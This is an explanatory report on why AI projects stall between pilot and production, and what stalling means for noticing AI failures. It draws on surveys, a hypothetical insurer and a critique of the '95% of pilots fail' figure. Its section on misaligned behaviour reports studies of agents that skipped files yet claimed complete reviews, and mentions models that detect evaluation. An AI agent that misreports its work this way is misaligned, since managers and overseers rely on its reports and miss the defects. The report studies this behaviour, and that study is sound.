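# Why organizations stall after adopting AI, and what that means for noticing its failures

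## What a stalled AI project is and how failures come to be noticed

Organizations usually adopt an artificial intelligence (AI) system in steps. A small group tries it, managers review the results, and then they either extend it to everyone who could use it or drop it. Many projects stall before that decision, and the trial continues with the same few users. Managers and consultants treat this mostly as a problem of cost and return. It also matters for safety, because people discover many of an AI system's faults only when they use it for real work, and a stalled project gets less of that use.

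An imaginary insurer employs 2,000 claims handlers. A year ago, it gave 50 of them an AI assistant for a three-month trial. The assistant reads the documents in a claim, summarizes them and proposes a payment. The same 50 people still use it, and the company has neither approved it for the other 1,950 nor withdrawn it. If the assistant occasionally skips a document and its summary doesn't show the omission, the long trial could make the insurer either more or less likely to find the fault before it does serious harm. With 50 handlers instead of 2,000, the fault has fewer chances to occur and does less damage. The 50 may also read each summary more closely than a whole company would, unless they stopped reading closely months ago.

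### Pilot, production and stall

The insurer is running a pilot, which is a limited trial of an AI system, with few users or tasks, before a decision about wider use. Production is routine use in real work, where people or other systems depend on the output. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It surveyed developers of AI agents, which are systems that take actions over several steps, such as editing files or running software. The questionnaire described production as use by the intended users "in a live operational environment", and a pilot as release to "a controlled group of users or environments".

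Neither definition depends on size, so a pilot at a large bank can have more users than a small firm's production system. A pilot can also affect real work. The insurer's 50 handlers use the assistant to settle actual claims, so the assistant's errors can already cost customers money. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) treat the period after deployment as starting once a system is in "at least partial working operation", which would include this trial.

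Scaling means extending a system from pilot to production, or from one production use to many teams and tasks. A stall is a lasting failure to take that step, whatever the cause. This includes the insurer, as well as a company whose assistant works every day in one department but never reaches the next. A project that managers cancel has ended, so it is not a stall. Nobody has settled how long a failure must last to qualify, which makes stalls hard to count. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, sorts organizations that use AI into experimenting, piloting and scaling, and 44% of respondents put theirs in the scaling group. But a survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish a pilot on its way to production from one that is stuck.

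*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes adoption, the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider social process through which the level of adoption rises. The insurer has adopted AI and would say so in any survey, though 97.5% of its handlers work as they did before. Whole economies can show the same gap, which matters because the discovery of faults depends more on hours of use than on the number of users. The essay cites a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

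### Unreliable and misaligned behavior

Unreliable behavior consists of errors a system makes while doing its assigned task, such as inventing facts or giving inconsistent results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents and answers that cited non-existent policies on reduced fares for bereaved passengers. At the insurer, the equivalent would be a summary that gives the customer's deductible as $500 when the policy sets it at $1,000.

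Misaligned behavior pursues something that the user or developer did not want, such as ignoring an instruction or hiding an action. For example, a manager might ask an agent to read every file in a software team's backlog and write a plan for the coming weeks, and the agent might open only some of the files but report that it reviewed them all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI models on five file-review tasks, including one like this. Nothing in the prompts encouraged dishonesty, and the files were short enough for each model to read in full. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened, and even one distinctive line from a file was enough to count the file as touched. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent still missed at least one file. Among those runs, 52.8%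 of the reports falsely stated that the review was complete, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap.

When an agent falsely reports that it reviewed every file, the project looks like a success to the manager. An invented legal precedent can be checked against a law library, but an unopened file leaves no trace in the agent's report, so the manager's only evidence that the review was complete is the agent's own statement. The harm comes from missing whatever the unread files contained. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in their files, and agents that falsely reported a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

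The pattern also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described, 679 reports concerned agents that misstated what they had done. One user later found that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files, though it had reported otherwise. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database change in which the agent announced "All tasks complete" after two tests passed, although its code did not finish the required work under a condition that the tests did not cover. Such collections include only failures that somebody found, so they are better evidence that the behavior occurs in ordinary work than of how often it occurs.

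Whether a false report counts as misaligned or merely unreliable is open to argument. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question by making no inference about intent, and an agent may simply have lost track of what it had read. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to approach it, by splitting a model's errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the scatter from one run to the next. For squared error the two add up exactly:

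expected error = bias² + variance

If the right payment on a claim is $1,000, an assistant that proposes $900, $1,000 and $1,100 on three tries has no bias but a good deal of variance. One that proposes $790, $800 and $810 is nearly consistent but averages $200 too low. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal would produce the second pattern, but so would an outdated price list. In the paper's experiments, variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer and took more steps, which is a reason not to read every odd result as a sign of a hidden aim. One incident is seldom enough to tell bias from variance, so somebody has to see the behavior several times.

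### How people notice a failure

Testing before release usually comes first. Someone runs the system on cases whose right answers are known and counts the errors. The insurer, for example, could compare the assistant's proposals on 500 closed claims with what experienced handlers paid. Testing requires having those answers and thinking of the right cases to include. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it relied on information that would not exist when a hospital needed the prediction. The developers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", evidently did not expect conversations of more than a handful of turns,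 and the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones.

Agents are even harder to test because they choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that most organizations lack the resources to test such behavior thoroughly. Misaligned behavior is also hard to test for. Rao and colleagues point to models that detected they were being evaluated, and such models may behave differently in use. Many teams also have no set of known answers to test against. Pan and colleagues found that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions in live use.

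After release, the worker reading the output is the person most likely to notice a failure. In the same survey, 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation, which requires someone who has time to read the output properly and knows what a right answer would be. The best evidence for the value of human evaluation comes from one small system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. All were silent, meaning that every automatic indicator stayed normal while the system was failing. In one, an error message slipped into the notes from which a language model wrote a daily digest, and the model produced a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, while 4,286 automatic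 tests kept passing through most of them. That share is weak evidence about tests in general, because a failure caught by a test would not have entered the record. Human reading was also slow, with failures going unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and Wu, as the system's owner, knew better than most users what its output ought to look like.

Workers may also check an AI system's answers less over time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term calibration debt for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it has earned. They argue that a run of satisfactory answers raises trust, and that severe failures are too rare to lower it again. They base this on earlier research and took no measurements of their own, but it fits a handler in the twelfth month of a trial fairly well.

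Even a worker who catches an error may not report it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, counted misalignment only where the developer objected in the conversation, so it missed cases where developers quietly rejected the agent's work or fixed it by hand. The insurer's handlers can likewise reject or fix bad summaries every day without telling their managers, who will see a trial without problems.

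Logs and automatic alerts can catch failures that no worker reports, but they need a record of what the system did and a rule for what should cause concern. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical rule from Microsoft, which raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls to a service fail within 60 minutes. This rule catches calls that fail outright, but it misses a wrong summary because the call that produced it still succeeded. Between June 2020 and February 2024, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software, so the gap may have narrowed since.

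A record of each step an agent takes is more useful than its final output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends setting alerts for unusual sequences of actions and for steps that fail repeatedly, and having experts regularly read a sample. A record of steps would make the insurer's fault easy to find, but only if someone compared the documents the assistant opened with those in the claim. In Wu's system, one component ran in a degraded mode for five days while nobody read the log line that reported it, and 67 automatic checks passed for months because they were running empty code. A company's log also doesn't cover shadow AI, the tools that employees use without approval.

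Customers notice only the errors that reach them, and they complain only if they can tell that something is wrong and it hurts them. Claimants may write in about an underpayment but probably not about an overpayment. The complaint then has to reach the right people. At Microsoft, many incidents in the generative AI services passed from team to team, and they took an average of 1.12 units of time to bring under control, against 0.65 for other services (the company withheld the actual hours). Pilots often exclude customers. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they release to their own staff first, because errors do less harm there and people are at hand to catch them. This is sensible, but it leaves out people who have good reason to object to a wrong answer.

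The last group is outsiders, such as researchers and journalists, who need access to the system and a reason to look at it. Smyth and colleagues could examine twelve models because anyone can pay for them or download them. Nobody outside the insurer can examine its claims assistant that way, although they can test the underlying model. News coverage also introduces bias, since a skipped document in a household claim is unlikely to be reported. One participant in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained that the incidents people monitor are "so dependent on news coverage". Public databases collect incident reports, which are records of a failure shared beyond the team that saw it, but each database applies its own criteria.

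A stall affects how much people use the system and how much attention each use receives. If every handler settles 20 claims a day over 220 working days, the insurer's pilot covers 220,000 claims a year, and full production would cover 8.8 million. A fault that does harm once in 10,000 claims would then cause harm about 22 times a year in the pilot and 880 times in production. The stall keeps the number of claims at the pilot's level. How many of the harmful cases anyone notices depends on who is reading, what the logs keep and whether a handler who spots a gap tells anybody. During a stall, that attention could persist or decline, since a trial that nobody is deciding about may keep its careful readers or may have lost the manager who used to ask them what they found.

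## How many organizations stall, and where

No survey counts stalled projects directly. Researchers ask organizations whether they use AI at all, how far they have got with it, or what share of their pilots reached production, and news stories often quote the answers as if they measured the same thing. Yet managers at the insurer with 50 handlers on a year-old trial would answer "piloting" if asked about its phase and "none" if asked what share of its pilots had reached production.

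### How far organizations say they have got

For McKinsey's 2026 AI survey, Tinkoff and colleagues collected 1,719 responses online between May 4 and June 8 from people in 97 countries, and weighted them by each country's share of world output. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. Among these respondents, 22% said their organization was experimenting with AI, 34% piloting it and 44% scaling it. A year earlier, the shares were 32%, 30% and 38%, so *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reported that nearly two-thirds had not begun scaling AI.

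The scaling group grew by six points in a year, and the piloting group grew by four as organizations left the experimenting phase. Following the same respondents from year to year would help separate pilots that are progressing from those that are stuck. McKinsey could do this because 552 people answered in both years. Tinkoff and colleagues used that group to check their findings on headcount, and its answers on phase could show how many pilots from 2025 were still pilots in 2026.

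Thirty-seven percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating earnings, essentially the same as the year before. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and also called its value significant. Flat earnings are poor evidence of a stall because a company can use AI heavily without making more money from it. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. The amount of use is what matters for finding faults, since an assistant that adds nothing to profit can still skip documents in 8.8 million claims.

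For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the consulting firm Deloitte asked 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, all at director level or above, to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments had moved into production. They answered in August and September 2025. A quarter put it at 40% or more, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months, or by March 2026 at the latest. The 40% line is only a rough measure of stalling. A company with three of its ten pilots in production falls below it, even if the other seven began last month or managers cancelled them for good reasons.

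Later surveys used different questions, but they suggest that many of these leaders were too optimistic. The market research firm IDC rates organizations on a scale of AI maturity from "ad hoc" to "optimized". Its latest benchmark dates from May 2026 (Fioretti, 2026) and covered 1,900 organizations (Blake, 2026). IDC (2026) reported in August that 61.3% were still in the two lowest stages and that the average score had risen from 2.39 to 2.43. The share at the top stage rose from 0.4% to 3.1%. If each stage counts as one point, growth in that top group accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in the average, so the other organizations hardly moved. IEEE ComSoc's *IDC Survey of Networking Leaders* describes a separate IDC study from April 2026, in which organizations that had expected to go beyond early, selective use of AI largely had not done so.

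McKinsey's six-point rise is also hard to reconcile with Deloitte's forecast that the share of companies past the 40% line would more than double in half a year. Both could be right if many companies moved small pilots into production in single departments without spreading them further. Those companies would still have stalled by the definition used here.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

The best-known figure on stalled AI projects is much weaker than any of these. In August 2025, Fortune and Inc. reported that 95% of AI pilots fail, and Forbes applied the number to enterprise AI as a whole (Raynovich 2025, *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*). The number came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues 2025), a report from Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and designs ways for AI agents to work together over networks. Between January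 and June 2025, the team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences. The report's summary states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI.

The interviewers asked suitable questions. They asked executives how many generative AI pilots they had launched since January 2024, how many of those were now deployed at scale, and whether any deployment had brought a measurable return. The first two answers would give a success rate for pilots, and the third would give the share of organizations with no return. The chart that supports the claim shows neither. It gives the share of organizations that reached each of three steps:

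| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Embedded or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% comes from subtracting the 5% in the bottom row from 100%. But 80% of the organizations never piloted a task-specific tool, so they cannot have failed with one. Of the 20% that did, 75% had not succeeded (15 out of 20). For general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, four in five pilots led to implementation. Challapally and colleagues put the rate at about 83%, so fewer than 20% of the organizations that piloted these models had not succeeded with them.

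"Zero return" does not follow either. The team counted a task-specific tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. If all 2,000 of the insurer's handlers used the assistant every day and each saved a few minutes, the assistant could still fail this test. In the methods appendix, the test is instead deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable indicators. The report also describes the 5% as a share of organizations in one place, of pilots in another and of custom tools in a third.

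The sample is also small. If the chart is based on the 52 interviews, 5% is two or three organizations. Three successes out of 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 16%. Challapally and colleagues call their figures "directionally accurate" and concede that six months of observation may be too short for complex systems, which would make success look rarer than it is.

Kevin Werbach, a Wharton School professor whom Raynovich quotes, read the report several times and wrote of the 95% figure, "I still can't understand where it comes from". He asked the project to release its data or retract the report. Raynovich adds that NANDA has a stake in the conclusion. The report does blame stalls on tools that cannot learn, and it recommends the kind of connected agents that NANDA is working on. But Raynovich's own counter-evidence, a database of more than 130 company case studies, cannot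 settle the rate because, as he acknowledges, it collects successes.

The *Executive Survey* from Bain, another consulting firm, seems at first to show the opposite. Bain surveyed 197 companies in the third quarter of 2025 and presents the results as a "counternarrative" to the belief that AI never gets beyond the pilot stage. In software development, 40% of pilots had moved to production at scale, compared with 32% in customer service and between a fifth and a third in sales, marketing and other knowledge work.

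With the right denominator, the NANDA chart's figure for task-specific tools is 25%, which falls within Bain's range. NANDA counts organizations and Bain counts pilots, so the match may be partly luck. Still, neither source supports a 95% failure rate, and in both, most specialized pilots had not reached wide use when the researchers asked. Even in Bain's best category, 60% of pilots were still below scale.

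Bain's brighter headline, that 80% of uses met or exceeded expectations, applies to a narrower group. It covers only the 59% of companies that were adopting generative AI in a meaningful way. Of the respondents who said it had met expectations, 62% reported better business results, and 78% of those could point to higher revenue or lower costs. Multiplying the four shares gives

0.59 × 0.80 × 0.62 × 0.78 ≈ 0.23

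which is Bain's figure for all respondents who had measured a financial gain. A vendor's number that circulated in 2026 has a similar problem of definition. Blake traces the claim that only 21% of AI initiatives scale to Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, and the 21% covers only initiatives that reached production and also showed measurable returns. Production without a measured return, which for safety is just as much real use, falls outside it.

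### Why the official figure is so much lower

The consultancies mostly agree that nearly every organization now uses AI, but the US Census Bureau's figure is much lower. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 25.0% of US employers had used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to a running table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year, divides it into six groups, and every two weeks invites one group of roughly 200,000 to respond. The survey covers businesses of every size but leaves out farms, government and a few other categories. Responding is voluntary, and only about 20,000 businesses did so per round in late 2025, so the Bureau reweights the replies by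 state, sector and size.

Most of those businesses are small. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), shows that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but only 27% of employment, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employees account for 56% of employment. The Census survey counts each firm once, whatever its size. Suppose a town has 99 shops with ten workers each and one factory with 1,000, and only the factory uses AI. The adoption rate is 1% of firms, but about half of the town's workers have an employer that uses AI. McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large organizations, with 36% working for organizations that have more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

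Allen compares the Census figure with two other US surveys and thinks differences in sampling and unit of analysis are probably the biggest reason for the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper that appeared a month later, recalculates the Census results by employment, which makes it possible to test this explanation. The figures below are all from November 2025 to January 2026.

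| What the figure measures | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI, each firm counted once | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| The same survey, with firms weighted by employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | Allen |
| Executives' reports of AI use, with firms weighted by employees | 78% | Allen |

Weighting by employees raises the Census figure by 14 points, but the executive survey's figure is 60 points above it. Firm size therefore explains a substantial part of the gap, but something else explains most of it.

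The measured rate of AI use depends partly on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Since October 19, 2026, the question has used the words "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces that change to a presidential order and wonders whether it will affect the answers. The effect looks small so far, with a rate of 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the first after it.

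Survey results also depend on who answers. In late 2025, 10% or 11% of Census respondents did not know whether their business used AI. Senior executives may be better informed, but Allen points out that they may also face pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure. Respondents may also differ in what they count as AI use. A Census respondent may count only substantial use, while a consultancy's respondent may count one team's chatbot subscription.

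Other estimates fall in between. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers may not resemble the average employer.

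The share of organizations that stall depends heavily on which organizations are counted. If a quarter of US firms use AI, most firms have no pilot that could stall. Those that do are larger than average and account for a far larger share of workers than of firms, and they are the ones that answer McKinsey and Deloitte's surveys. The consultancies' figures describe that group fairly well, but they greatly overstate how many businesses in general have reached the point of stalling.

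The Census data also show that firms predict their own first use of AI quite well. In the survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms' plans implied that adoption would reach 22% within six months, and the actual rate from May to July 2026 was 20.6% to 21.8%. Allen found the same for the first half of 2025. Forecasts of scaling, such as those Deloitte collected, seem much less reliable.

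### Large firms, office work and software

Larger firms are generally more likely to use AI. Willison averaged six successive Census surveys up to October 4, 2026, and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 27.9% of firms with 50 to 99 and 21.1% of firms with five to nine. Firms with one to four employees were slightly ahead of that last group, at 23.3%. Allen cites earlier research showing that young firms, which also tend to be small, are active users.

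Larger organizations are also further along. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 54% of respondents from organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling AI across the enterprise, compared with a third of those from smaller ones. The gap is widening fastest for agents. The share of large organizations scaling them rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at about 22%.

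Challapally and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their interviews, companies with more than $100 million in revenue ran the most pilots but had the lowest rate of moving them to scale. The best mid-sized companies took about 90 days to go from pilot to full implementation, while large ones took nine months or more. Their evidence is thin, but the two findings are compatible. A bank that has moved ten of its 60 pilots into production is scaling AI by McKinsey's measure, but up to 50 of its projects may have stalled, while a firm whose only pilot succeeded has no stalled projects. Large organizations could therefore have most of the world's working AI systems and most of its stalled ones.

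The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) ranks the information industry first, with 39.7% of businesses using AI in early May 2026. Finance and insurance followed at 33.9%, and retail was at around 14%, compared with 19.8% nationally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that between half and 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI. McKinsey also reports results by industry, but only 44 respondents answered its question on agents for insurance, so a single answer changes that result by more than two percentage points.

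The Census researchers found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Workers who used generative AI mainly used it to write, analyze documents and search for information. Two-thirds of the firms using AI said it only assisted with tasks and replaced none. An organization can report that it has adopted AI because its marketing team uses it to write drafts, even if its claims, payroll or purchasing departments have never tried it.

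Software development is ahead on most measures. Bain found that 73% of companies used AI for it, up from 66% a year earlier, and that pilots reached scale more often there than in any other area. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents, and 31% of those at large organizations, reported scaling coding agents, which write and change software. Nearly a third said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product because it could use such tools to build the function itself. Companies then use these in-house programs in their ordinary operations, including some companies whose other AI projects are stuck in trials.

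In McKinsey's survey, 12% of respondents across all industries reported scaling agents in information technology, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing, the lowest share of any business function. Among technology companies, 31% reported scaling them in software engineering. The overall figure for software engineering is probably lower because it includes many organizations that write little software of their own. Some respondents may also treat coding tools as separate from agents when they answer a general question about agents.

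### What the surveys do not ask

Most of these numbers come from people at the top of organizations. Of the 1,490 McKinsey respondents who described their own experience with AI at work, 654 were top executives, 424 were other executives or senior managers, and 195 were individual contributors, the people most likely to read an AI system's output line by line. Deloitte surveyed nobody below director level. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Someone who uses AI that little will see few of its errors firsthand.

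In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 47% of midlevel managers and individual contributors reported at least one strain from using AI, such as mental fatigue or an overwhelming volume of output, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. If executives see less of the strain, they probably notice fewer failures too.

The survey questions mostly concern progress, money and plans. McKinsey does ask which AI risks organizations are working to mitigate, including inaccuracy and unauthorized or unintended actions, but a company that has caught 50 such actions could give the same answer as one that has caught none. About a third of dissatisfied companies told Bain that the technology had worked in the pilot but had not scaled. That answer could describe an assistant that made too many mistakes or one that cost too much to run.

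Challapally and colleagues came closest to asking about failures. They interviewed users as well as executives, and asked what worked and what frustrated them. When participants rated how often various obstacles got in the way of scaling, concern about the quality of the model's output came second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. The ratings show how often people raised this concern, but not what the systems had got wrong or whether anyone had reported it.

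Some AI use also happens outside official pilots. Workers at more than 90% of the companies that Challapally and colleagues surveyed said they regularly used personal AI tools for work, but only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. The Census researchers found a smaller gap, with workers using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms and only 18% of firms reporting its use in a business function. An executive can therefore truthfully report a stall while employees are using AI on their own.

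McKinsey's questionnaire also has no question about how long pilots last. The insurer's claims director could not use it to report twelve months of piloting or a skipped document.

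## Why AI projects stall

The insurer's assistant may still be limited to the same 50 handlers for reasons unrelated to how well it reads a claim. The old claims archive may be hard to connect, or nobody may have the authority to approve a wider launch. The project may also have stalled because a handler caught the assistant skipping a document. Several causes often act together, but a survey usually records only the one a manager thought most important.

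### Old systems and scattered data

For a trial, the insurer's engineers can copy a few thousand claims into one folder. Production needs a live connection to every system that holds part of a claim, such as the policy database, the scanned letters and the payment records. Some of these systems may be decades old, and each has its own format and access rules. Costa (2026), drawing on experience at an IT services firm, points out in *The Deployment Wall* that the assistant has to follow those rules too, so what it may retrieve depends on which employee is asking. The insurer can overlook these differences in access with 50 trusted users but not with 2,000.

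AI projects can stall when each new site requires the same work again. HiveMQ, which sells software for connecting industrial data, describes factories that buy machine controllers from different suppliers and use different names for the same measurement. A system built for the first factory does not fit the second, so the second installation costs nearly as much as the first. Managers see costs rise in proportion to the number of sites and withdraw funding, even though the AI worked. In HiveMQ's 2026 survey, 48% of respondents named old systems and isolated data as a top barrier.

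HiveMQ sells a remedy for this problem, but more neutral evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 US factories and found that AI use was associated with recent infrastructure such as cloud computing, but not with older on-site computer systems. Only 22.8% of the factories used any AI in 2021, so this finding is better at explaining which factories start using AI than which ones stall. In late 2025, the research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 IT infrastructure managers. Of those who had suffered setbacks, 38% said poor or missing data had directly caused a project to fail, and the same share blamed a lasting lack of skills.

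### Redesigning the work

An AI assistant that summarizes insurance claims saves little time if handlers still read every document and send each claim through the same approvals. To gain more, the insurer has to decide who checks the summaries, retrain its handlers and change the order of the work, which reduces output at first. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve because productivity dips below its starting level and then rises past it.

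Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson set out the idea in 2021. As *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) summarizes it, technologies with very wide uses need complementary investments in new processes, training and organization, which firms record as current expenses instead of capital. If the insurer takes 200 of its 2,000 handlers off claims for a year to rebuild the process, it still pays 2,000 people but settles 36,000 claims a day instead of 40,000. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the 200 are building something valuable that the accounts leave out. If each of the 2,000 handlers can later settle 23 claims a day instead of 20, productivity ends up 15% above its original level. After correcting for such hidden investment, the three economists estimated that by 2017 US total factor productivity (output relative to labor and capital together) was 15.9% above the official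 figure.

In that account the dip is largely a measurement error. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the curve in AI use itself and found that factories lost real output as well. They built an index of how widely each factory used AI and linked it to production records. Factories one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after controls for size, industry, management and other technology. A second method, based on whether a factory's manager named missing AI expertise as a barrier, gave a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on such expertise, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard it as typical. It also rests on the assumption that AI expertise affects productivity only through AI use, which nobody can test directly. Factories using AI also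 showed other signs of disruption, as they held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff.

The upward part of the curve appeared among factories that survived the dip. Among the younger of these factories, each standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. The data do not show when the returns turn positive, and they cover the kinds of AI, such as machine vision, used before chatbots became common.

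Older factories suffered most of the losses, and about half of their loss came from giving up structured management practices, such as regularly reviewing performance figures and tracing problems to their causes. A factory would also need those routines to notice a new system's mistakes, so dropping them can hide faults as well as reduce output.

Evidence from the generative AI period is thinner. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers large US companies from 2016 to 2025, finds a J-curve in the profit margins of non-technology firms but no clear one among technology firms. It also notes that the non-technology firms with most to gain may have adopted AI more aggressively, which would produce some of the same pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that software teams are now at the bottom of the J-curve because they have adopted AI tools faster than ways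 to verify their output.

A project whose returns follow a J-curve stalls when managers judge it during the dip. *The AI Transformation Gap Index* assumes that costs arrive in the first 12 to 18 months and that value builds up over 24 to 42 months. A claims director who reviews the assistant after one year would see mostly costs and have little reason to expand it.

Many organizations avoid the dip by not changing how they work. Tinkoff and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations earning the most from AI had fundamentally redesigned workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The top group had only 92 respondents, and its success may have paid for the redesign. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) cites monitoring data in which 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools. In separate tracking of more than 120,000 workers, about 2% of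 AI users had made the tools a consistent part of their work.

### Running costs

Adding a user to ordinary software often costs little, but AI providers commonly charge by the amount of text the model reads and writes. If each claim cost the insurer 50 cents, the pilot would cost $110,000 a year and full production $4.4 million. An agent that takes many steps per task can cost much more. According to Tinkoff and colleagues, the price per unit of text has fallen, but use has grown faster.

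One in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. The share ranged from 12% in consumer goods and retail to 25% in technology. The organizations earning the most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. Cost therefore seems to limit heavy users at least as much as organizations stuck in trials.

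Uncertainty about what AI will cost may stall projects as much as the cost itself. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, 93% of respondents reported exceeding their AI budgets. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports that only 26% of organizations can see in real time what AI costs them at scale. A finance director who cannot predict the cost of 8.8 million claims may prefer to keep paying for 220,000 claims.

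Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) reports that nearly half of business leaders in another KPMG poll had scaled back AI agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. This share is much larger than McKinsey's one in five, partly because KPMG's wording also covers agents that were affordable but did too little.

### Ownership and approval

One manager can often authorize a pilot, but production also needs approval from security, legal and purchasing staff, and someone who will answer for the system's errors. Without that person, the pilot tends to continue by default, because it is nobody's job to expand or end it. Leaders disagree about who is responsible for the business results of AI. In the poll that Technology Magazine reports, 24% said the chief executive was ultimately responsible, while 29% pointed to a broader mix of top executives.

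Reviewers can also stop a project over risks that have not yet caused harm. CIO Dive (2025) reports an S&P Global survey of more than 1,000 people in which the average organization had scrapped 46% of its trial projects before production. Respondents named cost, data privacy and security as the top obstacles. AvePoint's *The AI Pilot Paradox* reports that 40.7% of organizations cancelled the rollout of a generative AI assistant in 2026, up from 31.7% a year earlier. AvePoint blames unclear ownership, data access and risk, problems it sells software to manage. Hale (2026), in *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'*, reports that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects because their goals were unclear.

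### TV 2: experiments that stayed local

Employees at TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster with a staff of about 1,000, used AI widely and had ample permission to do so. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people there between January and March 2026 and a company survey from October 2025 with 260 responses. Of the survey respondents, 82% used AI and 38% used it every day. One interviewee described a culture in which "anything goes".

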